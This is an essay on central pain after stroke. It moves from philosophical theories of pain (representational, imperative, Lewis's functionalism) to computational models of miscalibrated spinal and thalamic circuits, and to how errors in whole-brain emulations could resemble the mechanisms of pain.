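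Feinstein and colleagues tested this idea in a man they call Roger. When he was 28, a viral infection destroyed 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, 90% of his insula and all of his amygdala, on both sides of the brain. At 55, he put a hand into water at 0°C on four days, with a curtain blocking his view of the hand. He rated the intensity of the pain in some sessions and its unpleasantness in others.

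Roger kept his hand in the water for 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His rating reached the top of the scale in three of the four sessions and 8.7 out of 10 in the other. His face, voice and physiological responses also indicated pain. When the water was warm, his ratings stayed near zero.

Roger's brain had 27 years to reorganize, so the regions he lost may still matter for suffering in other people. The healthy men were also much younger, averaging 29, so it is unclear whether his pain was greater than normal. But the experiment shows that a person can suffer without these regions. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the regions may regulate pain more than they produce it.

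Activity in a "pain region" doesn't by itself establish suffering. Some brain damage and some drugs seem to remove the suffering while the person still feels and reports the pain, so a scan could show strong activity in the remaining pain pathway whether or not the patient was suffering. Roger's case shows that a person can still suffer after losing most of the brain regions associated with the unpleasantness of pain, so the loss of those regions doesn't rule suffering out. In central pain, too, the evidence that patients are suffering is their distress rather than their bursting thalamic cells.

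### Central pain as a false report of damage

Philosophers disagree about what makes an experience a pain, and central pain is a useful test because nothing is wrong with the part of the body that hurts. Representational theories hold that a pain is an experience of something happening in the body, much as seeing a tree is an experience of something in the garden. According to *Pain and representation*, these theories usually say that a pain represents a disturbance with certain features at a certain place in the body. Michael Tye holds a strong version, in which what a pain represents fully determines how it feels. On this view, Frau R's pain was a kind of illusion, because it represented damage in an undamaged arm.

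On this theory, central pain is an illusion but still real, because an illusion is a real experience with false content. Bain's definition of unpleasant pain explicitly includes experiences that represent damage inaccurately. The theory also explains why a patient feels the pain in an arm when the fault is in the brain.

It is harder to explain why central pain should still represent damage. On Tye's view, an experience represents whatever normally causes it when the senses are working well. In someone who has had central pain for ten years, the experience may have had almost no connection with damage. Tye can answer that what an experience represents depends on how the system works in good conditions, and a brain after a stroke isn't in good conditions. This answer works if the stroke triggers the same brain state that an injury would. But if the stroke creates a state that no healthy brain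 is ever in, there are no good conditions in which that state tracks damage. Nobody knows which is true of central pain.

Critics also objected that representing damage doesn't explain why pain is unpleasant, since a person can notice damage without minding it. Brian Cutter and Tye answered that pain also represents the damage as bad for the person, a reply Martinez discusses in *Tye's new take on pain*. Bain holds a similar view and uses it to explain asymbolia. On this account, someone who stops caring about their body also stops experiencing damage to it as bad, so their pain is no longer unpleasant.

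In central pain, both parts of this content are false, because there is no damage and so none that is bad for the patient. Yet patients who know this suffer just as much. Defenders of a representational theory can compare this to a visual illusion, in which two lines still look unequal after someone has measured them. The comparison explains why knowing the truth doesn't help, but not why a patient with central pain has an excellent reason to want the experience to stop, when a person who sees the lines wrongly has little reason to. The pain itself is bad for the patient, and a representational theory has to explain how an experience can be so bad when everything it represents is false.

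### Central pain as a pointless command

Imperative theories hold that a pain is a command. The pain of a sprained ankle, for example, is a command to protect the ankle. Central pain is then a command to protect a limb that needs no protection. Commands can't be true or false, so central pain is not an error in the way it is for Tye.

Klein's *Imperativism* answers objections about cases similar to central pain, though it doesn't discuss central pain itself. Klein treats a headache as a command to protect the head, even though protecting it does no good. Klein thinks any evolved pain system will sometimes produce useless commands, and that these don't count against its overall usefulness. Klein also treats phantom pain in a missing hand as a command, one that nobody could obey, and compares it to impossible orders that soldiers still feel they have to try to follow.

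The second answer fits pain below a spinal cord injury quite well. A man with burning pain in paralysed legs can't protect them by moving, and nothing he does satisfies the command. Klein suggests that such commands may help explain why chronic pain is so harmful.

A reader of Klein's article raised a more difficult problem, which is that pain seems less like an order than a physical push. A soldier who works out that an order is illegal, or that the commander is confused, may stop feeling any need to obey it. People in pain can't do this. Someone with central pain may know that the arm is healthy, but it still hurts.

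Klein replies that people accept the body's authority because they care about their bodies, not because they have thought about it, and it is very hard to reason oneself out of caring. On this view, patients with asymbolia have lost that care, so the commands continue but the patients no longer feel bound by them. The reply is consistent, and it correctly predicts that knowing about the stroke won't reduce the pain. But it explains why people obey the command better than it explains why the command feels so awful, particularly when there is nothing useful to do.

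In *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, Martínez develops a version of the theory from Grahek's account of asymbolia. Martínez had earlier proposed that a pain is roughly a command for a bodily disturbance to stop. Central pain is awkward for that proposal because there is no disturbance in the painful limb. If the command is therefore already satisfied, it is odd that the pain continues. A better answer is that the pain has two parts, a sensory part that wrongly represents a disturbance and a command for that represented disturbance to stop. But this makes central pain a misrepresentation again, so the imperative theory loses its advantage over Tye's.

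Central pain can be real pain under both kinds of theory, and neither gives a reason to doubt what patients report. Both also rely on the assumption that a state produced by a damaged brain has the same content it would have in a healthy brain.

### Lewis's madman

Other philosophers, known as functionalists, define pain as whatever state is typically caused by injury and in turn causes wincing, distress and attempts to make it stop. David Lewis tested this view with two imaginary characters in his 1980 paper *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*.

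The madman's pain feels like other people's, but exercise on an empty stomach causes it. It turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want to get rid of it. The Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects, but physically it consists of fluid filling small cavities in his feet. Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* that simple functionalism can't allow for the madman, and that a theory identifying pain with a particular state of the human brain can't allow for the Martian.

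Central pain is a partial, real version of the madman's pain. It often lacks the usual cause but keeps most of the usual effects:

| Case | Usual causes | Usual effects | Usual human brain state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Central pain | No, or only in part | Mostly | Unknown |
| Pain asymbolia | Yes | Few | Partly |
| Mad pain | No | No | Yes |
| Martian pain | Yes | Yes | No |

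If a damaged brain is processing ordinary signals from a limb incorrectly, the cause of the pain is still partly normal, since those signals come from the body. The effects are not quite normal, because patients may wince when a sleeve touches them but barely notice a pinprick.

Central pain therefore refutes the crudest causal definition, on which every pain must come from an injury, but few functionalists hold that view. Lewis defines pain by what is typical in a population, and Elliott shows in *Of Mice and Madmen* how this allows for exceptions. A completely paralysed man can be in pain although he can't wince or pull away, because the same state would make most people do so. Likewise, a stroke patient can be in pain without an injury if injuries cause the same state in most people.

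Patients with central pain complain, sleep badly and look for relief, so central pain does not show that a state could be pain without any of its usual effects. They also judge that they are in pain, which Lewis counts as one of pain's effects in the *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983). People with asymbolia are more like Lewis's madman because their pain lacks some of its usual effects, but its cause is an ordinary pinprick or burn. Central pain roughly matches the madman's unusual causes and asymbolia his unusual effects, so a person with both conditions would be much closer to Lewis's case.

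Lewis's solution was that someone is in pain if they are in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide*, lists what might make a population appropriate: it is us, the person belongs to it, the person isn't exceptional in it, or it is a natural kind such as a species. The madman is in pain because he is human and is in the state that plays the role of pain in humans.

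This solution could give the wrong answer about central pain. Suppose that a stroke produces severe suffering through a brain state that never occurs in healthy people. If the relevant population has to be all humans, the solution implies that the patient isn't in pain, because that state doesn't play the role of pain in that population. Lewis could choose a smaller population, such as people with similar strokes, in whom the state does play that role. But then the choice of population seems to depend on already knowing that the patients are in pain.

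Schwitzgebel objects that Lewis's account makes one person's pain depend on other people. Suppose a state plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in one man and a few others like him. On Lewis's account, that man is in pain, and he could turn his pain into hunger by killing everyone who isn't like him. Schwitzgebel thinks every materialist solution to the problem has some equally strange consequence. It seems plainly wrong that how much a stroke patient's arm hurts should depend on what happens in anyone else's brain.

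*Painful reasons* raises a different objection to functionalism, that pain has its effects because it hurts, and not the other way around. Patients would naturally explain themselves this way, saying that they ask for surgery because the pain is unbearable. Lewis would answer that being in pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of which state is pain is also a theory of which state hurts. Central pain can't settle this disagreement, because in these patients the hurting and its effects occur together. The disagreement would matter more for a computer model that showed all the effects, since a functionalist could count them as evidence of pain while a critic could still ask whether anything hurt.

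## Computer models of miscalibrated pain circuits

No existing computer model comes close to showing all the effects of pain. Modellers have simulated the wiring of a whole fruit fly brain, but most models of mammalian pain circuits cover a single neuron or a small part of the spinal cord. These models calculate neural activity, and none is evidence that a simulated circuit feels anything. They are useful because a modeller can change one parameter, keep everything else the same and see how the output changes, which is rarely possible in an animal. This can show how large an error has to be before a circuit responds to a harmless touch as it normally would to an injury.

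### One neuron with too much chloride

When a spinal neuron has too little KCC2, chloride builds up inside it and weakens inhibition, but it is hard to guess by how much. GABA normally makes the cell's voltage more negative and also makes its membrane leaky, so some of the current from excitatory synapses drains away. This second effect is called shunting. The membrane leaks whatever the chloride level, so shunting might still keep the neuron under control.

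In *Reduction of anion reversal potential subverts the inhibitory control of firing rate*, Prescott, Sejnowski and De Koninck (2006) tested this in a model of one neuron from the outermost layer of the dorsal horn. The model had a cell body, an axon and dendrites divided into 60 short sections, whose voltages the program calculated separately. They sent it random excitatory and inhibitory signals and raised the reversal potential for GABA and glycine from the healthy value of −70 mV to −45 mV in 5 mV steps. With 120 mM of chloride outside the cell, a rise from −70 to −55 mV corresponds roughly to an increase in chloride inside the cell from 9 to 15 mM.

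The "normal amount" of inhibition in this table is one inhibitory signal for every two excitatory ones:

| Reversal potential | Firing with the normal amount of inhibition | Effect of adding more inhibitory signals |
|---|---|---|
| −70 mV | About 60% of the rate without inhibition | Reduces firing further |
| −60 mV | Above 60% | 2.4 times the normal amount brings it back to 60% |
| −55 mV | About 100% | Four times the normal amount is not enough, but eight times is |
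| −50 mV | About 113% | Increases firing further |

A shift of 15 mV was enough to make inhibition ineffective, and a shift of 20 mV turned it into excitation. The excitation occurred even though GABA could not have triggered a spike by itself at −50 mV, just below the model neuron's firing threshold of about −49 mV.

Shunting failed to prevent this because a leaky membrane also recharges faster after each spike. The leak drains current, which slows firing, but the faster recharging speeds it up. When excitation is strong enough to keep the average voltage above the firing threshold, the two effects roughly cancel. To check this, Prescott and colleagues made the membrane leakier without adding inhibition, and the neuron fired faster at the same average voltage.

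Extra inhibition can hide the problem for a while, but a neuron that depends heavily on it can then become overactive more suddenly, after one more small change. With eight times the normal inhibition, a shift from −55 to −50 mV raised firing from 47% to 128% of the uninhibited rate, compared with a rise from 101% to 113% with normal inhibition.

Prescott and colleagues concluded that the shift Coull's group had measured in rats with injured nerves was almost certainly too large for extra inhibition to offset. That conclusion depends on their assumption about how much extra inhibition a real spinal cord can supply. The result held for other kinds of model neuron. One that fires steadily lost its inhibition at the same point, and one that normally fires a single spike lost it at around −50 mV.

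Inhibitory neurons can also accumulate chloride. They would then be less inhibited and fire more, perhaps making up for some of the lost inhibition. *Excitatory neurons are more disinhibited than inhibitory neurons by chloride dysregulation* (Lee, Ratté and Prescott, 2019) found that excitatory neurons in the dorsal horn lose more inhibition than inhibitory neurons do, so the extra firing is unlikely to restore the balance fully.

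### Letting touch into the pain pathway

A model of one neuron can't show where the neuron's extra input comes from. In *Reduction in inhibitory control is sufficient to generate hyperalgesia*, Sousa, Szucs and Aguiar (2013) simulated a large network of spiking neurons and found that weakening inhibition was enough to exaggerate the response to a painful stimulus. To explain allodynia, a model also has to show how signals from a harmless touch reach the pain pathway.

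*Multiscale Computer Model of the Spinal Dorsal Horn* (Medlock, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2022) describes a more detailed network. Each model neuron has its own ion channels and reproduces the firing pattern of a real type of spinal neuron. *Spinal Dorsal Horn Network Model* (Medlock and Sekiguchi, 2022), the online description of the code, lists the types, most of which biologists identify by a protein the cells make. Three kinds of sensory fibre supply the input, including touch fibres and C fibres. The output is the firing of projection neurons, which send signals to the brain.

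Experiments had shown roughly which types of neuron connect, but not how strongly. Medlock and colleagues found suitable strengths with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies the strengths and keeps the versions that work best. They stopped when the simulated projection neurons responded to different pressures on the skin at the rates other researchers had measured.

Medlock and colleagues then weakened inhibition in the model and, in separate tests, removed particular types of neuron. In animal experiments, blocking inhibition lets touch fibres activate cells that normally respond only to painful stimuli, and the model's projection neurons responded as those experiments would suggest. This is a reasonable test because the researchers had tuned the model to normal responses, although they knew beforehand which results it should reproduce.

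*A Computational Model of Dorsal Horn Circuits' Contribution to Neuropathic Pain* (Ramne, 2025) uses a much simpler model, which calculates only the average firing rates of three populations: excitatory, inhibitory and projection neurons. In the healthy version, touch strongly activates the inhibitory neurons, and the projection neurons stay almost silent. When Ramne strengthened both the connection from touch fibres to the excitatory neurons and the connections among the excitatory neurons, touch alone made the projection neurons fire.

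Ramne also simulated 40-second episodes in which sensory neurons fire together, as they sometimes do in mice after a nerve injury. For some combinations of touch and pain input, the altered circuit's projection neurons were still firing strongly 40 seconds after the episode ended, because the excitatory neurons kept one another active. Someone recording only from the spinal cord might mistake this circuit for an independent generator of pain, although an outside signal had started the activity. The simulated fibres also kept firing between episodes, at 4 Hz compared with 1 Hz in the healthy version, so the model doesn't show that the activity would continue without input. Ramne chose the connection strengths to reproduce known features of pain and did not check the model against recordings from spinal neurons.

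### Different faults with the same result

Biologists call a system degenerate when different arrangements of its parts produce the same result. *The pros and cons of degeneracy* (Goaillard and Dufour, 2014) gives the genetic code as an example, since several triplets of DNA letters stand for the same amino acid. Degeneracy usually makes a system more robust. In a pain circuit, it also means many different faults can cause the same overactivity.

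Suppose that a neuron fires when its voltage rises 10 mV above rest. A light touch excites it by 30 mV, and also activates inhibitory neurons that lower its voltage by 30 mV:

| Circuit | Excitation | Inhibition | Net change | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 30 mV | 30 mV | 0 | No |
| Inhibition too weak | 30 mV | 20 mV | +10 mV | Yes |
| Excitation too strong | 40 mV | 30 mV | +10 mV | Yes |
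| Both faults | 40 mV | 20 mV | +20 mV | Yes |
| Two errors that cancel | 40 mV | 40 mV | 0 | No |

If a circuit has both faults, touch still makes the neuron fire after repairing only one. The last circuit responds normally to touch even though both strengths are wrong, so a normal response doesn't show that the parameters are correct.

Medlock and colleagues got a similar result with the genetic algorithm, which produced very different sets of synaptic strengths that all made the spinal network work normally. They suggest that such hidden differences may explain why circuits respond differently to the same damage. This could be one reason why only some people with nearly identical injuries develop pain, but the model covers only the dorsal horn, so it is only an analogy for strokes.

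In *Mechanisms for dysregulation of excitatory-inhibitory balance underlying allodynia* (2025), Ginsberg, Lempka and colleagues worked out which faults require the smallest changes to a healthy circuit. They began with a model of one excitatory and one inhibitory population of neurons, both receiving touch input. They counted a circuit as healthy if ordinary touch activated only the inhibitory neurons, and if removing those neurons made the excitatory ones fire. They sampled 5,000 combinations of connection strengths that met these conditions and calculated the smallest change to each that would let ordinary touch activate the excitatory neurons.

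About 52% of these circuits failed most easily when their inhibitory neurons became less responsive to touch. In the other 48%, the inhibitory neurons could keep firing at their full rate, but the excitatory neurons became less sensitive to them and more sensitive to touch. The changes needed were about 30% in the first group and 20% in the second, as a percentage of the range of values that each connection strength took in healthy circuits.

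The easiest way to break the circuit depended on its wiring. Ginsberg and colleagues modelled pain from gentle pressure with two inhibitory populations of neurons that jointly controlled one excitatory population. The easiest way to break this circuit was to make the less active inhibitory population respond even less to touch. Their model of pain from brushing needed four populations, two of them excitatory and arranged in sequence. In roughly half of these circuits, the smallest change that broke the circuit was in how the last excitatory population responded to inhibition and touch. In only about 2%, it was the same change in the earlier excitatory population.

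Ginsberg and colleagues call the smallest changes the most likely causes of allodynia. That would be true if diseases disturbed every connection about equally, but a disease that reduces KCC2 doesn't. The results are better evidence of how many ways a circuit can fail than of which failures occur in patients.

Experiments have found evidence of degeneracy in sensory neurons outside the spinal cord. In *Criticality and degeneracy in injury-induced changes in primary afferent excitability*, Ratté, Zhu and colleagues (2014) started with a two-variable model neuron and added a sodium and a potassium conductance, which measure how easily those ions cross the membrane. With the sodium conductance at 2.0 and the potassium conductance at 2.5, a steady stimulus produced one spike. When they swapped the two values, a strong enough stimulus made the neuron fire repeatedly, as some touch neurons do after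 a nerve injury. Changing either conductance could switch the neuron between these firing patterns, and raising both together could leave its behaviour unchanged.

Researchers then tested the model's predictions in touch neurons from healthy rats. None of 23 untreated cells fired repeatedly, but blocking potassium channels made 8 of 15 cells do so. In other cells, they used dynamic clamp, in which a computer calculates the current that extra sodium channels would carry and injects it through an electrode. This made 9 of 19 cells fire repeatedly. Some of the rest might have needed larger changes than the method allowed.

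Ratté and colleagues think degeneracy helps explain why drugs often fail against neuropathic pain. A drug may block one overactive channel while changes in other channels keep the neuron overactive. Goaillard and Dufour suggest targeting two or more types of channel at once. A healthy circuit can also produce abnormal output if its input is abnormal. In *A Computational Model for Pain Processing in the Dorsal Horn*, Crodelle and Maia (2021) kept the spinal circuit unchanged but distorted the signals arriving from damaged sensory fibres, and the network's responses changed markedly.

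### Turning up the gain after a loss of input

A neuron's own regulation can also miscalibrate it. Neurons tend to keep their average firing rate within a certain range. When researchers silence cortical neurons in a dish for a day or two, the neurons' excitatory synapses become stronger. After a lesion, this homeostatic compensation might amplify activity that doesn't reflect the state of the body.

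Let a neuron's firing rate be

$$r = g(x + s)$$

where $x$ is its input, $s$ is the random activity, or noise, that arises inside the circuit, and $g$ is the gain, which sets how strongly the neuron responds to both. Suppose a lesion removes four fifths of the input and the neuron then raises its gain until its firing rate is back to normal:

| | Gain | Input | Noise | Firing rate | Part of the rate due to noise |
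|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesion | 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Just after | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| After compensation | 3.7 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 3.7 |

The new gain is 11/3, or about 3.7. The neuron fires as much as it used to, but noise now accounts for a third of its activity instead of an eleventh. The new gain also amplifies any other signal that still reaches the neuron, so a touch that used to add 3 to the firing rate would now add 11. If the lesion had removed all the input, the gain would have had to rise to 11, and the neuron's entire output would be noise.

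Homeostatic compensation would explain why patients can have poor sensation and exaggerated responses in the same skin, and why the pain can take time to develop. But the evidence that it causes central pain is indirect, and some findings count against it. Compensation is too slow to explain pain that starts with the stroke, and most people with thalamic strokes have no pain, although their neurons have presumably lost input too. Thalamic cells also fire single spikes at a low rate after spinal cord injuries, which one wouldn't expect if compensation had restored their normal activity.

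The calculation also doesn't explain how the compensation would cause pain, since it only returns the neuron's average rate to normal. For the patient to be in pain, either other neurons would have to respond to the amplified noise as they would to a pain signal, or the compensation would have to overshoot. Researchers could test the idea by measuring how strongly surviving neurons respond to a fixed input soon after a stroke and again months later, and comparing patients who develop pain with patients who don't.

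### Pain as a prediction

In the spinal models, pain signals mostly travel in one direction, from the skin towards the brain. Predictive models treat pain as the brain's estimate of what is happening in the body, which combines incoming signals with what the brain expects. A simple version is a weighted average:

$$P = w\,i + (1 - w)\,e$$

Here $P$ is the estimate, $i$ is the incoming signal, $e$ is the expectation, and $w$ is the weight on the signal, between 0 and 1. Ideally, $w$ is high when the signal is reliable and low when it is noisy. With invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 10, an uninjured body can produce very different estimates:

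| Situation | Signal ($i$) | Expectation ($e$) | Weight on signal ($w$) | Estimate ($P$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain expected, signal trusted | 0 | 6 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Pain expected, signal mostly ignored | 0 | 6 | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| Noisy signal, mostly ignored | 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Noisy signal, trusted | 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

If the signal gets too little weight, a false expectation of pain survives, and if it gets too much, noise turns into pain. Errors can also last when each estimate becomes the next expectation. An expectation of 6 falls to 0.24 after two rounds when $w$ is 0.8, but it is still about 2.1 after ten rounds when $w$ is 0.1. This helps explain how pain might persist after a stroke has cut off reliable signals, but not why someone whose arm had never hurt would begin to expect pain there.

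In the Embodied Predictive Interoception Coding (EPIC) model, which Lisa Feldman Barrett and W. Kyle Simmons proposed in 2015, the front of the insula sends predictions about the body to the posterior insula. The posterior insula compares them with signals from the thalamus and sends back the difference, called the prediction error. Lemos and colleagues apply the model to central post-stroke pain. They propose that the comparison fails because the stroke leaves the signals from the thalamus missing or distorted, and that the system that picks out important signals then becomes overactive and amplifies them too much, causing allodynia, hyperalgesia and spontaneous pain.

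Lemos and colleagues point out that the insula is often overactive in people with neuropathic pain. That fits the EPIC account, but it also fits lost inhibition or a simple increase in gain. Like Craig's theory of lost cold signals, the EPIC account also doesn't explain why most people who lose the same input have no pain.

Saab and Barrett (2017), in *Thalamic Bursts and the Epic Pain Model*, suggest that thalamic bursts carry prediction errors to the cortex and help a person cope with pain. They admit that some studies have found more bursting with pain and others less. They also identify a contradiction in the evidence. The thalamic reticular nucleus causes bursts by inhibiting relay cells, yet it seems to be less active in chronic pain, which should mean fewer bursts. They propose activating that nucleus with light in animals while recording from both the thalamus and the cortex.

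Saab's laboratory found that connections between the thalamus and somatosensory cortex weakened when rodents were in pain, while slow waves in the cortex grew stronger. This is evidence against thalamocortical dysrhythmia, the theory that the thalamus drives those waves. Saab and Barrett attribute them to signals exchanged between the somatosensory cortex and areas that generate predictions. In rats, the link between prefrontal and somatosensory cortex did become stronger during neuropathic pain, but in people with moderate pain it became weaker. They explain the opposite results by a difference between rat and human prefrontal cortex. That may be right, but neither result gives much support to a theory that can explain both. Their paper contains no equations, and they leave a formal model to future work.

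In *Predictive coding models for pain perception* (2021), Yuru Song, Zhe Chen and colleagues presented two mathematical models of the somatosensory and anterior cingulate cortex of rats. One describes how predictions and prediction errors change the rhythms of the two areas, and the other simulates interacting populations of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. By adjusting the parameters, they reproduced features of recordings from healthy rats and rats with chronic pain, including activity that occurred without a painful stimulus. This shows that a predictive model can produce such activity, but not that rats or people with central pain have the wrong weights, because other models could fit the same rhythms.

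### Circuits grown from human cells

Researchers can also change a parameter in a circuit of living neurons. *Decoding Pain* describes mouse sensory neurons and dorsal horn neurons that grew in neighbouring compartments and formed working synapses. After researchers cut the sensory neurons' fibres, stimulating those neurons made the dorsal horn neurons fire more than before. *Recreating the human brain* describes an assembloid, made by growing small pieces of thalamus-like and cortex-like tissue from stem cells and joining them. A variant of CACNA1G, the gene for one of the T-type calcium channels that produce thalamic bursts, changed the activity of the thalamus-like tissue.

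In 2025, Kim and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had joined four such pieces, representing sensory neurons, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex. Activity became synchronized across the whole chain. They then altered SCN9A, the gene for a sodium channel that sensory neurons need to signal pain. Without this channel, which is also missing in people with a rare inability to feel pain, the synchrony broke down. A variant that makes the channel overactive and causes extreme pain in people made the activity excessively synchronized. Changing one gene therefore altered activity throughout the circuit. However, the channel acts mainly in the sensory neurons, so this was closer to a faulty input than to central pain.

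Sergiu Pașca, who led the work, has said the assembloid does not feel pain because other parts of the brain would have to process its signals first. Feinstein's patient Roger suffered without most of the regions usually associated with pain's unpleasantness, which is a reason to be cautious about naming the parts that pain requires. But Roger still had most of his brain, whereas the assembloid has only a rough version of one pathway.

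## Emulation errors that resemble the causes of central pain

An emulation of a whole human brain would contain the thalamus, the insula and the rest of the brain's pain system, along with any mistakes its builders made in copying them. Nobody can build one yet, but researchers have turned wiring maps of the whole fruit fly brain into working models, and some of the errors in those models resemble the faults that researchers suspect of causing central pain.

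### How researchers build a brain model

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, give an unusually full record of what can go wrong. They built a model of 172,433 cells from a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, and deliberately ran it without correcting the map or tuning the parameters. The work has four steps, and errors can enter at each:

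1. **Map the connections.** In this map, 156,311 connections run from a neuron back to itself, and the people who made the map expect most of these to be mistakes. The map also has only about a fifth as many output synapses per Kenyon cell, a type of neuron that helps flies learn about smells, as an earlier map has.
2. **Assign parameters.** A program predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images, and this determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. It got the two APL cells wrong. In a real fly they inhibit the Kenyon cells, but in the model their 22,926 synapses excite them.
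3. **Run the model.** The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump failed to activate its motor neuron. In the animal, electrical synapses join the two cells, but the map records only chemical ones.
4. **Compare the results with real animals.** A good match doesn't prove that the parameters are right, because Zanichelli and colleagues point out that many different sets of parameters can produce the same activity.

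Minnick and colleagues took their parameters from an earlier model of the brain alone, which Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Each neuron has a voltage $v$ and a synaptic input $g$:

$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = v_0 - v + g, \qquad \tau_s \frac{dg}{dt} = -g$$

The resting voltage $v_0$ is −52 mV, and the neuron fires when $v$ passes −45 mV. The time constants $\tau_m$ and $\tau_s$ are 20 and 5 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, it changes the input $g$ of each neuron it connects to by

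$$\Delta g = s\,n \times 0.275 \text{ mV}$$

where $n$ is the number of synapses in the connection, and $s$ is +1 if they excite and −1 if they inhibit. Solving these equations shows that one excitatory synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.043 mV, so about 160 have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

Only $n$ and $s$ come from the map. All the neurons have the same threshold and time constants, and all the synapses have the same strength. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that Shiu and colleagues found this strength, 0.275, by trial and error, choosing a value at which tasting sugar would activate MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts.

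This crude method works surprisingly well. Shiu and colleagues used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would activate MN9, then stimulated the same types in living flies. Ten of the 11 types predicted to activate MN9 made the flies extend their mouthparts, compared with only four of the other 95. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths in the model, sugar activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, so the success depended on the real wiring.

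### The distance to a human brain

In September 2026 an international group published a complete map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system. The map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, one of the laboratories involved. Within two weeks, people had posted videos in which the virtual fly seemed to play video games, and a Reddit user worried that someone was torturing it. Mineault replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains were not conscious.

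Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, says an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and chemical modulators, accurate neural activity, and plasticity. No existing model has all of these, even for a worm. Schons thinks the main obstacle is getting the data to set the parameters, since ordinary gaming hardware can already run a network the size of a fly's brain.

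Complete maps of larger brains are much further off. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the equivalent human sample covers 0.00007% of the brain, and that proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Imaging a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at current speeds, although newer methods may need fewer.

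Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, but they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan. Their model ran about 120 times slower than a brain and simulated about five minutes of brain time. Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. An article from the Allen Institute (2026) also puts human emulation a few decades away, but it draws on the same team's work, so it isn't an independent estimate.

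### What a wiring map leaves out

Zanichelli and colleagues list much that a wiring map usually leaves out, and several suspected causes of central pain are among the missing items:

| Usually missing from the map | Changes that may contribute to pain |
|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | Long-term potentiation where C fibres meet spinal neurons |
| Types of receptor and transporter | Loss of KCC2, which weakens or reverses inhibition |
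| Ion channels | T-type calcium channels in bursting thalamic cells; extra Nav1.3 after spinal injury |
| Neuromodulators | Changes in the noradrenaline that adjusts signals in the spinal cord |
| Activity of glia | Microglia that respond to CCL21 or release BDNF |

An animal whose pain circuits had become oversensitive could therefore have almost the same wiring map as a healthy one. Builders could also start with a perfect map of a healthy brain, wrongly guess the values it lacks, and produce circuits that behave as if they had been injured.

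Researchers can recover some of this information. In the mouse somatosensory cortex, the size of a synapse predicts its strength fairly well, and electron microscope images show size. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and it also lets researchers label particular proteins, which might include the chloride transporter KCC2. Chloride itself would be harder to measure, because it is dissolved in the cell and is unlikely to stay in place while researchers preserve and wash the tissue. They would probably have to infer its level from the transporter.

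Glia appear in the images, but most models omit them. The fly model contains 6,281 glial cells only because Minnick and colleagues left them in and modelled them as neurons. This had little effect, since all the mislabelled cells together produced 0.003% of the model's spikes.

### Comparing errors with clinical mechanisms

Six kinds of emulation error could plausibly produce something like a known mechanism of central pain. Something is "needed" if the fault wouldn't have its effect in an emulation without it, which may differ from what caused the fault in a patient.

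| Error | Mechanism it resembles | Plasticity needed? | Glia needed? | Body signals needed? | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or truncated input pathway | Stroke or spinal injury that cuts the spinothalamic tract | Probably, in most cases | Unknown | Perhaps | Close at first, then uncertain |
| Missing inhibitory cells | Lost inhibition in the dorsal horn or thalamus | No | No | For pain from touch | Close |
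| Wrong sign or strength of inhibition | Chloride build-up after loss of KCC2 | No | No | For pain from touch | Close |
| Wrong ion channel settings | Thalamic bursting, or extra Nav1.3 | No | No | Not always | Close in the cell, uncertain for pain |
| Global gain too high | Central sensitization | No | No | Usually | Loose |
| Plasticity acting on abnormal input | Slow changes before late-onset pain | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Unknown |

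**Missing inhibitory cells.** In rodents, switching off inhibitory neurons in the zona incerta is enough to cause hypersensitivity, so an emulation that lacked those neurons would have a very similar fault. The Fudan model may already have this fault, because only its excitatory neurons make long-range connections. It would therefore lack the inhibitory pathway from the zona incerta to the posterior thalamus, unless it treats that pathway as local.

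The effect would depend on how active the rest of the brain was. In the model by Shiu and colleagues, every neuron is silent until something excites it. Removing inhibition from a silent neuron does nothing, because it has no activity to suppress. This caused one of the model's known failures. In real flies, activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom makes the mouthparts extend, probably because Phantom suppresses another inhibitory cell that normally restrains the feeding circuit. The model predicted no movement because the second cell wasn't firing.

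Minnick and colleagues found a similar problem with a neuron that steers walking flies. Stimulating this neuron turned the simulated fly the wrong way unless the model included background activity from the smell receptors. Current fly models are therefore bad at reproducing the release from inhibition that Head and Holmes proposed in 1911. A more realistic emulation, with neurons that fire all the time, would be much more vulnerable to this release.

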